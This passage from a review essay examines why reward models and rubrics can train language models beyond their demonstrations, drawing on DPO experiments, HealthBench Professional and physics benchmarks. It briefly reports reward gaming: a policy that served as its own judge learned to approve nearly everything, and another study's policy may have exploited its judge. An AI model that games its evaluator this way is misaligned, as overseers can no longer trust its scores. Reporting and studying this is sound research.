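Swamy and colleagues tested this on summaries of forum posts, using open models from the Pythia family. They first fine-tuned each model on human-written summaries. For the direct route, they then applied DPO to about 93,000 human comparisons. For the indirect route, called online DPO, they used the same comparisons to train a reward model, starting from the same fine-tuned model. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring summaries became a new pair for DPO. Both routes used the same loss function and settings, so only the training pairs differed.

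GPT-4o then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones for 600 posts. Swamy and colleagues report how often it preferred the model's:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on human summaries | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO with two passes over the data | 52.2% | – |
| Fine-tuning, then online DPO | 56.1% | 60.8% |
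| Fine-tuning, then DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

A perfect copy of the human writers would win about half the time. Models trained only to copy them fell far short of that rate, while models trained against the reward model exceeded it. For the smaller model, running online DPO after ordinary DPO added 9.6 points without new human data, while a second pass over the comparisons added 2.5 points.

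No people judged these summaries, and GPT-4o may favor features of machine-written text that readers don't. In an earlier version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues also calculated how well each policy met the training objective, without using GPT-4o, and the online stage improved that figure too.

Online methods often have the added advantage of new information from labels. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes versions of DPO that collect new preference pairs from the updated model in every round and perform much better than DPO on fixed data. If a person or a stronger model labels these pairs, the labels add information that the original data lacked. The summarization experiment controlled for this by taking its labels from a reward model trained on the old comparisons.

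### Explanations that fall short

Perhaps training on the policy's own answers is more useful than training on somebody else's. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) found an advantage for methods that sample from the current policy and make bad answers less probable. Swamy and colleagues ask how this could help when the labels contain nothing new. In theory, one could compute the best policy for a given reward model without sampling any answers. This isn't feasible for real text, so fresh samples might still help in practice.

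Swamy and colleagues tested one way redundant samples might help. A Sudoku with more squares filled in is easier to solve, even if the original clues already determined the solution. If the policy's labeled answers make the search easier in the same way, more of them should help more. The team nearly tripled the number of prompts, but the win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one.

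DPO also has less control over how far the policy drifts from its starting model, because it trains only on a fixed set of answers. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap. But their online and offline runs used the same penalty for drifting. In earlier work, adding a penalty measured on the policy's own answers did not fully close the gap.

Reward models might instead make better use of varied data, since the human comparisons covered summaries from many models. Swamy and colleagues replaced those comparisons with pairs of summaries written by the fine-tuned model alone and labeled by GPT-4o. DPO on this narrower data had a win rate of 56.8%, and adding the online stage raised it to 65.2%, nearly as large a gain as before. When the online stage started from the fine-tuned model, it reached only 58.8%, so its lead over DPO shrank from 6.4 points to 2.0. Swamy and colleagues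 consider the smaller lead unsurprising because that run mostly relabeled the same model's summaries with a less accurate judge. Still, the evidence against the varied-data explanation is less clear than the evidence against the Sudoku idea.

The last candidate explanation is that reward models score unfamiliar answers more accurately than DPO policies do. Swamy and colleagues found this, but they also found that reward models did better on new comparisons of the familiar kind. For the smaller model, the likelihood of held-out human choices was 0.593 under the ordinary reward model and 0.526 under the DPO policy used as a scorer, where guessing would give 0.5. Both started from the same model and learned from the same data, so this difference also needs an explanation.

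### A simple scorer narrows the search

That leaves the explanation introduced earlier, that a good scorer is easier to learn than a good policy. A reward model reads the finished summary and gives it a score. A policy has to choose the first word before the rest exists, so the probability of that word must reflect how well every summary beginning with it could turn out. The policy's score for a next token $a$ after the text $s$ amounts to

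$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } s,a} \exp r(y)$$

The reward $r$ may be a simple function, but $Q$ sums over all possible continuations and can be much more complicated. Reinforcement learning turns $r$ into $Q$, while DPO in effect has to learn $Q$ directly from the comparisons.

Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so a reward model trained on limited data tends to be a fairly simple scorer. DPO can also produce policies that fit the comparisons but are not optimal for any simple scorer. Swamy and colleagues prove that restricting DPO to policies that are optimal for simple scorers would make it equivalent again to training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning, provided the reinforcement learning finds the exact optimum. They know of no practical way to impose this restriction other than training a reward model first.

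Scoring summaries seems simpler than writing them. At picking the best of up to 25 summaries from a policy with 6.9 billion parameters, a much smaller reward model did nearly as well as one the policy's size. Larger reward models did not help a small policy either, but larger policies wrote better summaries.

On the two tasks above where scoring is no simpler than writing, the advantage was small or absent. Online DPO raised the win rate for two-word summaries only from 21.9% to 23.2%, and the ROUGE-L score fell from 0.354 to 0.352. A second pass of ordinary DPO reached a ROUGE-L score of 0.358, so the first policy still had room to improve. These results come from the smallest model on a single kind of task.

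The hypothesis also implies that the online method's advantage should vanish with enough data, because the comparisons would eventually determine the right policy. In the earlier version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues trained on various fractions of the comparisons. The online method's lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as the data grew, wider than in the final version's main experiment. They suggest that closing the gap in summarization would take far more comparisons than the dataset contains. They may be right, but the prediction remains unconfirmed.

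### Can a model learn to judge without learning to write?

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove that a policy does not have to learn to write in order to score. This challenges one part of this account, Swamy and colleagues' view that a policy makes a worse scorer because it has to learn to write.

DPO scores an answer by how much more probable it has become since training began:

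$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ a constant. A policy can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one while its chance of writing a correct answer grows by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. Suppose this factor is 100 and the starting model finds a correct answer once in a trillion attempts. The trained model could then rank answers perfectly and still find a correct one at most once in ten billion attempts.

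Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. A policy with a billion parameters, trained as a scorer, ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, but the policy produced no correct cycles.

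They argue that policies are weaker scorers because policies are too sensitive to wording. In one experiment, they trained both kinds of scorer to prefer a few fixed sentences expressing agreement over others expressing disagreement. Both learned this perfectly. On paraphrases, the ordinary reward model was still always right, but the policy was right only about 2% of the time. In a more realistic test, they trained both kinds on general chat data. Ordinary reward models ranked 75.2% of similar new pairs correctly, and policies ranked 64.6% correctly. On mathematics and code, however, policies did better, with 72.0% correct against 62.1% for ordinary reward models.

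This weakens one argument for the simple-scorer hypothesis, the difference on held-out comparisons, but does not refute the hypothesis. Razin and colleagues accept that a generation-verification gap may explain why the two routes produce different policies, and suggest sensitivity to wording as another possible cause. Sensitivity to wording may also fit the experiments in which the advantage disappeared. ROUGE-L rewards exact words, so the sensitivity does no harm there, and two-word summaries leave little room for paraphrase. Scoring therefore seems to help even without new information, but it is less certain that simplicity is the reason.

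### Two comparisons from 2026

DPO learns from comparisons and can go beyond the answers it trains on, so it isn't pure copying. Two more recent studies compare training on scores with supervised fine-tuning on written answers, and they reach opposite results.

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained Cohere's Command R7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, to follow instructions such as "write exactly three bullet points about Paris and do not use the word 'travel'". DeepSeek R1, a strong reasoning model, turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions without seeing a reference answer. The open model GPT-OSS-20B then answered each question about Command R7B's responses, and the reward was the share of yes answers. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the model on answers written by GPT-OSS-120B, which is six times the judge's size. They tested the results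 on IFEval, 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check exactly.

In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) studied what reinforcement learning adds once a model has learned from good demonstrations. They generated 1,877 problems in which a model must diagnose a faulty AI training run from its settings and logs. The model reports the fault, certain calculated values and corrected settings, and a program gives partial credit for each. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,200 correct answers from the program that generated the problems, then trained it further with reinforcement learning (GRPO). They also tried GRPO without the demonstrations.

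| Scores out of 100 | Starting model | Fine-tuning on answers | Reinforcement learning alone | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues, IFEval | 73.9 | 81.9 | 84.2 | – |
| Sagtani and Garg, hard problems | 30.9 | 82.8 | 32.5 | 83.0 |
| Sagtani and Garg, new problem variants | 34.0 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 85.8 |

Dash and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on the smaller model's scores beat fine-tuning on the larger model's answers by 2.3 points. Neither method trained on mathematics, but fine-tuning lowered the model's score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, from 87.6 to 83.6, while reinforcement learning raised it to 89.6. They suggest that fine-tuning forces the model to match a particular way of writing, while reinforcement learning leaves alone whatever the reward does not penalize.

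In Sagtani and Garg's experiments, nearly all of the improvement came from demonstrations. They chose in advance to test the gain from reinforcement learning on problems involving calculations and problems with interacting faults. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning added 0.22 points on the hard problems (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51) and 0.33 points on new variants (0.02 to 0.68). Reinforcement learning without demonstrations scored about 50 points lower than fine-tuning, even though its grader made no errors of judgment.

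### What could reconcile them

One difference is the quality of the demonstrations. Sagtani and Garg used answers that earn full marks by construction, so a perfect copy would score 100. Their fine-tuned model fell about 17 points short because it had not fully learned the task, not because of an imitation ceiling. A perfect copy of GPT-OSS-120B would still make that model's mistakes, which training on scores could correct.

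The evaluators differ as well. Checking for three bullet points and a forbidden word is much simpler than writing a good text that satisfies both conditions. The grader for the faulty training runs recalculates the correct values, so anyone who had the grader could produce the answers. This is close to the ROUGE-L case, where Swamy and colleagues expected no advantage from scoring and found none. (The parallel isn't exact, because the grader is a fixed program that nobody had to learn from data.)

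The policies also differed in how much reinforcement learning could learn from their answers. Command R7B met most of the instructions at the start, so a group of its answers probably included better and worse ones. Sagtani and Garg's fine-tuned model tended to repeat its mistakes. On 95 of the 160 hard problems it had not fully solved, its three test answers got identical scores. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers with identical scores. Sagtani and Garg suggest this is the likely reason for the small gain, but they did not test it directly.

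The amount of training may matter most. Sagtani and Garg ran 60 steps of GRPO with 16 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt, or 7,680 answers, using one random seed. Dash and colleagues trained for 500 steps on at least 128,000 answers, with a learning rate five times as high. Sagtani and Garg limit their claim to the scale they tested. Applying reinforcement learning to the model that Dash and colleagues fine-tuned would be a useful test, as would giving the diagnosis model flawed demonstrations.

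### What this means for rubrics

A rubric should help most when its criteria are much simpler than the answers they score. If a rubric spells out nearly everything the policy must write, fine-tuning on the same content may work just as well, and it gives the policy more guidance at every token. A mathematics answer key also states the conclusion, but it is far simpler than the derivation.

Breaking a judgment into simple parts can also make a weak judge more useful. When Dash and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-OSS-20B giving a single verdict on the whole answer, the trained policy scored only 80.8 on IFEval, less than the model fine-tuned on the larger model's answers. In a separate check on the starting model's answers, the judge recognized only 48% of fully compliant answers when it gave a single verdict, but 87% of satisfied requirements when it judged them one at a time.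 With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the checklist no longer helped on IFEval, where the policy scored 85.0 with it and 85.6 without it. A rubric apparently helps a stronger judge less, at least for instructions as explicit as these.

An evaluator does not have to come from a stronger source than the demonstrations. In the summarization experiments, the same human comparisons supplied both the demonstrations and the scores, and the judge used by Dash and colleagues was smaller than the model that wrote the demonstrations. But their checklists came from a strong model, which improved the results. In shorter runs of 200 steps with the 20B judge, the policy reached 75.1 with checklists written by the starting model, 82.4 with DeepSeek R1's checklists, and 85.9 with a list of the exact instructions stored with each prompt. If experts write better criteria than a language model does, their rubrics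 could bring a similar improvement without a better judge.

The judge still has to be able to tell better answers from worse ones. When Dash and colleagues used the starting model as the judge, even DeepSeek R1's checklists brought no improvement, and the policy finished at 73.8. When the same model was both policy and judge, and its weights changed during training, the IFEval score fell to 55.1 within 400 steps because approving nearly everything raised the model's reward more than writing better answers.

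## Physicians' answers graded by physicians' rubrics

If a rubric were just a demonstration rewritten as a list, physicians should score close to full marks on rubrics that physicians wrote. HealthBench Professional, a benchmark OpenAI released in April 2026, is the most direct test of this. Physicians wrote its rubrics and also wrote answers to be graded alongside those of language models.

### How the benchmark works

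HealthBench Professional has 525 cases. Each is a conversation between a clinician and an AI model that stops before the model's next reply, and the task is to write that reply. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool*, the cases cover consultations about patients, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations and the rubrics and adjudicated them in several stages, so more than one physician presumably contributed to each rubric. For comparison, OpenAI asked physicians to write their own replies to cases in their specialty, with web access and no time limit.

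The cases are deliberately hard. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third come from red teaming, in which physicians tried to find weaknesses in the models. OpenAI also overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

The judge is GPT-5.4. If it misses points that an answer makes, it lowers everyone's score, so its agreement with physicians matters. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) offers a rough guide from the original HealthBench, where an older judge, GPT-4.1, reached a macro-F1 of 0.71 against 6,200 grades by physicians. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts and equals 1 when the judge and physicians always agree.

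Long answers have more chances to meet criteria, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the rule, which for HealthBench Professional amounts to

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{raw score} - 1.47\cdot\frac{L-2000}{500}$$

where $L$ is the length of the answer in characters. GPT-5.4's answers averaged 3,308 characters, which lowers its score from 51.9 to 48.1. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points.

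The table combines the scores that The Decoder reported at launch with newer ones from OpenAI:

| Who wrote the answers | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.6 |
| **Physicians** | **43.7** |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 |
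| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4 |

The physicians' score is presumably adjusted for length too, since the launch scores for OpenAI's models match its length-adjusted figures. GPT-5.4 beat the physicians by 4.4 points on its own and by 15.3 points in ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot with clinical search and other medical tools.

The last figure, 63.4, comes from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. It may not be exact, because the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that the model's HealthBench values were later corrected for a misconfigured evaluation. An outside test supports a similar score. When a research collaboration ran HealthBench itself for *InclusionMed* (2026), GPT-6 Astra averaged at least 61.4 in each of five kinds of clinical work.

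OpenAI made the benchmark, the judge and several of the top models, so the judge may favor OpenAI's models. That bias can't fully explain why models outscored the physicians, because Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic, also scored about 17 points above them. The judge could still favor machine-written text in general.

### The same gap elsewhere, and one exception

In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in the original HealthBench while developing a method for language models to write rubrics. They gave the models any expert material that came with each benchmark. HealthBench's expert-written answers did not score highly under its own expert rubrics, so they presented these answers to the models as examples instead of ideal answers. The Chinese physicians whom Zheng and colleagues tested fit the same pattern, meeting about a third of the criteria in each case.

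But physicians do not always score low. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compares primary care physicians with conversational AI systems on clinical scenarios. On its case-specific rubrics, the physicians scored between 87% and 93% in all six areas, including history taking and treatment. The best AI system tied with them on triage and scored lower in the other five. A rubric therefore does not necessarily require more than physicians do, so the low scores on HealthBench Professional need an explanation.

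### Recognizing better answers than one writes

Physicians may be able to recognize answers that are better than the ones they write. Rubric scores alone can't establish this, because the rubric's criteria for a good answer might be wrong. Physicians would also need to compare whole answers.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) compares physicians' replies to representative health conversations with those of several models. The physicians had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses in all for accuracy, communication, completeness and other broad qualities. The panel rated the replies of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, above the physicians' replies on every criterion. It also found that the model's replies had fewer failures, such as missing a warning sign or not asking for information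 that the answer depended on.

The panel and the writers were different people, so the study does not measure how much better any one physician judges than writes. But if the two groups were similar, a typical physician can recognize answers that are better than those a typical physician writes, even without a case-specific checklist. OpenAI ran the study on its own product, and polished prose may have swayed the reviewers. Still, ratings like these are the best evidence that the gap on HealthBench Professional is partly a real difference in quality.

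### One physician against several

A group can also list more than any one member would think of. Suppose ten points belong in an answer, and each physician independently thinks of any given point 40% of the time. A physician's own answer then contains four of the ten on average. A rubric that merges the lists of three physicians contains

$$10\,(1-0.6^3) \approx 7.8$$

points. Each of the three would score about 51% on it, and a fourth physician with no part in writing it would score 40%. Nobody in this example recognizes more than they would write. The gap comes entirely from pooling.

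*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) shows how much information pooled judgments can contain. Gong, Li and Zhou reduced published articles to short pitches giving only the research question and the theory behind it. The task was to guess which of four prestige tiers the article's journal belonged to. For management research, 48 journal editors and editorial board members rated 120 pitches, with about three ratings per pitch. The researchers also fine-tuned four language models on the journal tiers of 4,479 other pitches.

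| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| 11 leading models with written criteria, average | 31.1% |
| Single editors, average | 36.2% |
| Editors' majority vote | 41.6% |
| Fine-tuned models | 55.0–59.2% |

The majority vote covers only the 89 pitches where it produced a winner. The editors agreed on exact tiers barely more often than chance would predict, though they agreed somewhat better on which pitches ranked higher. Yet thousands of past decisions, most of them probably just as noisy individually, contained a pattern that a small model could learn.

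The fine-tuned models did this purely by learning to reproduce recorded decisions. Individual errors averaged out, much as they did for the chess models that outplayed the people they learned from.

The study does not show that the models judge research better than editors do. A journal's prestige is only a rough measure of an article's quality, and the models trained on thousands of labeled pitches while the editors had none. The original decisions also drew on methods and results that the pitches left out. A larger vote did not help much either. With about 21 ratings per pitch, the majority vote of 174 junior researchers was right 40.8% of the time, about the same as the editors' vote. Learning from many labeled examples evidently works much better than pooling a few opinions.

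Written criteria also did poorly here. When Gong and colleagues gave the 11 leading models instructions based on expert criteria for originality and usefulness, the models still performed close to chance. Some of what a field knows about good work may never be written into a rubric, however many experts contribute.

Pooling probably accounts for part of the physicians' low score in HealthBench Professional, but nobody has measured how much. A simple test would be to have each physician write a rubric alone, wait a few months, and then answer the same case.

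### Effort and an unfamiliar format

Physicians with unlimited time may still not spend long on a reply, because writing out every relevant point is tedious and people who know the subject well may see little reason to do it. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, an article on the original HealthBench, notes that physicians don't usually answer medical questions in the style of a chatbot.

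The same article describes an experiment that partly tests this explanation. In September 2024, physicians who wrote without help scored below the models of the time, but physicians who started from a model's answer could improve it by editing. The draft saved them much of the writing, and they evidently knew enough to improve it. It may also have reminded them of points they would have missed, so the experiment can't separate effort from recognition. By April 2025, newer models' unedited answers were scoring higher than physicians' answers.

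The high scores in the study of primary care physicians also fit this explanation. Those physicians see patients every day, and the rubrics covered parts of that work, such as taking a history and choosing a treatment. But the scenarios and rubrics differ in so many other ways that the format may not be the reason.

If effort is the main cause, rubrics let physicians pass on, with little effort, knowledge that their demonstrations leave out. A physician can name a point in a one-line criterion, and the policy fits it into a readable answer. The policy can therefore outscore the physicians it learns from without any new medical insight.

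### Leaving things out on purpose

A specialist answering a colleague may give only the one recommendation that matters. This can be the better answer, but it will score badly on a checklist. *Does the Citation Matter?* used a large sample of HealthBench rubrics in which about 70% of the criteria described something to include and 30% something to avoid.

The length adjustment compensates for this only a little. Even an empty answer would gain 5.9 points from it, whereas leaving out half of the points on a rubric can lower the score by 50. The adjustment does penalize long-winded models. GPT-5.1 scored 48.0 before adjustment, but its answers averaged 4,863 characters, and the penalty lowered its score to 39.6, below the physicians' score. However, the adjustment does not penalize an answer for packing many marginal points into a short space.

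Length can't explain the newest scores, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were about 15% shorter than GPT-5.5's and its raw score was 6.9 points higher. The physician panel's ratings in OpenAI's study also weaken the case that physicians left things out deliberately. A good clinician might omit background, but the panel faulted the physicians more often for missing warning signs, which is harder to defend as brevity. The panel also valued completeness, however, so its ratings may share some of the rubrics' bias.

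This explanation would be the most worrying for training. If the rubrics overvalue completeness, a policy that outscores the physicians may be getting worse in ways they would notice. A later section covers training runs in which completeness rose while accuracy fell.

### Cases chosen for their difficulty

The physicians' score of 43.7 probably understates how well they would do on everyday questions. The conversations were selected for difficulty, and those that a strong model handles poorly are often hard for people too.

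The selection of cases is a poor explanation for the models' lead, however. Physicians looked for weaknesses in models, not in other physicians, so the selection should hurt models more. After seeing a model make a mistake, they presumably wrote criteria about that mistake, which a human might never make. This would hurt OpenAI's models more than other companies' models, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 still scored higher than the physicians. The physicians' panel also preferred the model's replies on representative conversations, which OpenAI had not picked for difficulty.

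### What the rubrics can and cannot measure

A policy that copied these physicians perfectly would score 43.7 on average. The best models score almost 20 points higher under the same rubrics, so the rubrics can distinguish between answers well above the level that cloning would reach. In this sense, a rubric differs from a demonstration because it can reward answers that score higher than those its authors' colleagues typically write.

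Results from Tkachenko and colleagues support the same conclusion. If a rubric contained nothing beyond what was in an expert's answer, a capable model should be able to reconstruct it from that answer. The researchers gave GPT-5.1 the physician's answer to each HealthBench question, along with sample answers from another run of the model, and had it write and refine a rubric. They then ranked the answers of eight models with this rubric and with the physicians' own. The average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.39, where 1 means the same order. Some of the mismatch must be noise from the judge, and GPT-5.1 may write imperfect rubrics, but the physicians' criteria seem to contain distinctions that their answers do not reveal.

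It is unclear how much higher models could score on these rubrics than the best ones do now. On the original HealthBench, OpenAI's models have not improved in a year, with an adjusted score of 57.7 for GPT-5 and 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI believes this benchmark is approaching a noise ceiling, the point at which grading errors hide any further improvement. A perfect answer may therefore score well below 100.

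The scores also don't show that a model has gone beyond the combined knowledge of the physicians who wrote the rubrics. If most of the criteria state conclusions, a full score means the answer contains everything several physicians thought of. Such a rubric is a composite demonstration, better than any single answer but still limited to what its writers know. A policy trained on it could outperform each of those physicians without discovering anything new, whereas AlphaGo Zero did make discoveries. OpenAI also hasn't said that it trained the models in the table on rubrics like these, so their scores are evidence of what rubrics can measure, not of what training on them achieves.

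A higher score does not prove better care, either. *InclusionMed* also tested the models on PhysicianBench, in which an AI agent works through simulated health records, looks up information, takes the necessary actions and documents them. The agent passes a case only if it passes every step. On treatment planning, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 39.1 in HealthBench Professional, but in PhysicianBench GPT-6 Astra passed 44.6% of the cases and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 53.3%. With about a hundred cases and one attempt at each, the PhysicianBench difference could be chance, but the 24-point lead in written advice clearly did not carry over to doing the work. PhysicianBench covers only work in health records, and the InclusionMed collaboration writes that clinical benefit needs a separate assessment.

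## Rubrics written from reference answers in medicine, science, physics and finance

Physicians wrote the HealthBench rubrics themselves, which is slow and expensive. Developers who need rubrics for tens of thousands of training prompts often have a language model write the criteria from a reference answer to each prompt. The policy is then scored on criteria drawn from an answer it could have been trained to imitate. Whether it can improve on that answer depends on how much of the answer ends up in the criteria, and in what form.

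### From a reference answer to a reward

Gunjal and colleagues built two training sets this way, each with about 20,000 prompts. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics for the medical questions, and o3-mini wrote those for the science questions. Each criterion had to make sense on its own, so that a judge without expert knowledge could apply it. The instructions discouraged copying large blocks of the reference but encouraged criteria that state its conclusions. One sample criterion credits an answer for saying that a CT scan without contrast is the most sensitive test for stones in the ureter.

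Rubrics differ in how much of the reference they contain. The sodium bicarbonate rubric shown earlier repeats most of its reference answer. In another published example, the question is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and the reference answer is a single sentence naming ethanol. Only one criterion, worth 5 of the rubric's 24 positive points, states that conclusion. The other criteria, such as explaining the difference by the polarity of the solvents, came from the question or from o3-mini's knowledge. If a policy trained on such a rubric writes better answers than the reference, the improvement may come from what o3-mini knew.

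The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained with GRPO on 16 answers per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The explicit reward was the weighted share of criteria met, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a listed fault. For the implicit reward, the judge received the whole rubric and gave each answer an overall rating from 1 to 10.

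Gunjal and colleagues compared these rewards with three simpler ones. The judge rated the answer from 1 to 10 without guidance, rated it against the reference answer, or applied the same four generic criteria to every prompt. The implicit version did best overall, with relative gains over unguided ratings of up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Generic criteria did poorly, so the checklist format alone doesn't explain the improvement. The implicit version did only slightly better than ratings against the reference answer. Both rewards draw on the same reference answer, so breaking it into criteria seems to have helped only a little.

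### How much the reference contributes

In a further experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, using the physicians' rubrics for the test. This let them compare several uses of expert help on the same kind of question:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating without guidance | 23.9% |
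| Judge's rating against the expert answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without the expert answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, from the expert answer | 35.9% |

Training on the expert answers themselves did worst, which is unsurprising because physicians' own answers score low on physicians' rubrics. Training on rubrics made from those answers scored 15.5 points higher, and the advantage was still 11.6 points when the model that wrote the rubrics had not seen the answers. Most of the advantage therefore came from reinforcement learning and from what a capable language model already knows about good medical answers.

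The reference added the remaining 3.9 points, but that figure depends on the rubric writer. When GPT-4o wrote rubrics without references, the policy reached 34.2%, almost matching the result with physicians' rubrics. These results support a weaker claim than Gunjal and colleagues' statement that expert guidance is crucial. Gunjal and colleagues also write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpassed ratings against the reference, but the margin in the table is only 0.3 points. Two runs with rubrics that o3-mini wrote from reference answers scored 35.9% and 37.2%, so differences of about a point may be noise.

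Gunjal and colleagues also tested whether rubrics help a judge choose between a physician-approved answer and a version that the model o3 had deliberately worsened. Across about 3,000 such pairs, rubrics helped judges of every size, and rubrics written from reference answers helped more than those written without them. The approved answer was presumably also the reference for the rubric, so a judge could succeed by checking which answer still contained the reference's points. The result is therefore good evidence that rubrics preserve the reference's content, but it doesn't show that they can recognize an answer better than the reference.

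### Documents the policy never sees

A reference can also be a document instead of an answer. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) used about 100,000 documents from the US Office of Scientific and Technical Information. GPT-OSS-120B generated questions from them, each with a source passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 criteria. The criteria list required elements, expected keywords and ways to check them.

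The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, received only the question, while the judge, GPT-OSS-20B, also received the passage and the rubric. The policy therefore had no text to copy, and it was rewarded for a fact only if that fact appeared in at least one of its 32 sampled answers.

On new questions from the same collection, the starting model met 26.1% of the weighted criteria. A model fine-tuned on question-and-answer pairs from the documents reached 41.8%, and the policy trained on rubrics reached 71.7%. Training on other questions can't have taught the policy most of the specific facts in these rubrics. It probably made the policy include in its answers many facts that the starting model already encoded.

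This comparison favors reinforcement learning, because the same judge scored both training and test answers and the fine-tuned model was never trained with rubrics. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may have learned to exploit the judge, and they had no human grades to check against. In a related comparison, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored about 7.1 out of 10, nearly matching GPT-OSS-120B, the model that wrote its rubrics. The result does not show that the policy surpassed that model.

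Bhattarai and colleagues then used four tests with fixed answers, which remove the risk of exploiting a judge:

| Test | Starting model | After rubric training |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Main | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.2% | 32.3% |

The gains on GPQA are the largest, but the starting model did no better than guessing among four options. Some of the improvement may come from working through questions more carefully, or even from giving answers in the expected form. The Diamond questions are a subset of the Main ones, so the two results are not independent. The policy answered 16 more of the 198 Diamond questions correctly, in a single training run.

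### Skills without the wording

Unlike a fine-tuning loss, a rubric reward doesn't depend on the reference's phrasing or order, so the policy can make the same points using its own reasoning and words. This could explain why training on written explanations improves performance on multiple-choice questions.

However, these experiments don't show that rubrics transfer skills better than copying does, because neither study reports how a model fine-tuned on the reference answers performs on GPQA or the mathematics tests. Gunjal and colleagues also selected their science prompts to match the subjects in GPQA-Diamond, so their test was not far from the training material.

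Transfer is possible with demonstrations too, since a model might learn general methods from worked examples, as people do. Cases where the reference is wrong and the policy is right are more informative, because following the expert and answering well then lead to different rewards.

### When the experts' solutions were wrong

Such cases have already come up in theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. The specialists also supplied solutions, and the researchers compared the models' final answers with them. Most of these answers were numbers that are hard to guess.

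GPT-6 Astra solved several problems that it at first appeared to have gotten wrong. When Chandra and colleagues looked more closely and consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions to these problems, and each corrected solution agreed with the model's answer. The model's final score was 49 out of 50. The people who wrote the faulty solutions were experts on the problems, which they had proposed themselves, so choosing better-qualified authors would not necessarily have prevented the errors.

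The researchers found these errors because a strong model disagreed with the experts. If the model had made the same mistake as an expert, its answer would have matched the key and nobody would probably have checked it. A key can therefore contain more errors than this kind of review finds.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, examined six physics benchmarks more systematically. Physicists reviewed questions in their own subfields and assigned 308 apparent model errors to three causes:

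| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Flawed question or reference solution | 194 |
| Grader rejected a correct answer | 95 |
| Model made a mistake | 19 |

The first row includes ambiguous questions as well as wrong solutions. For example, one question asked for the energy of a quantum magnet without specifying which of two common conventions to use, and the two give answers that differ by a factor of four. Graders could also fail at simple algebra. One gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form $\sqrt{6}P/18$.

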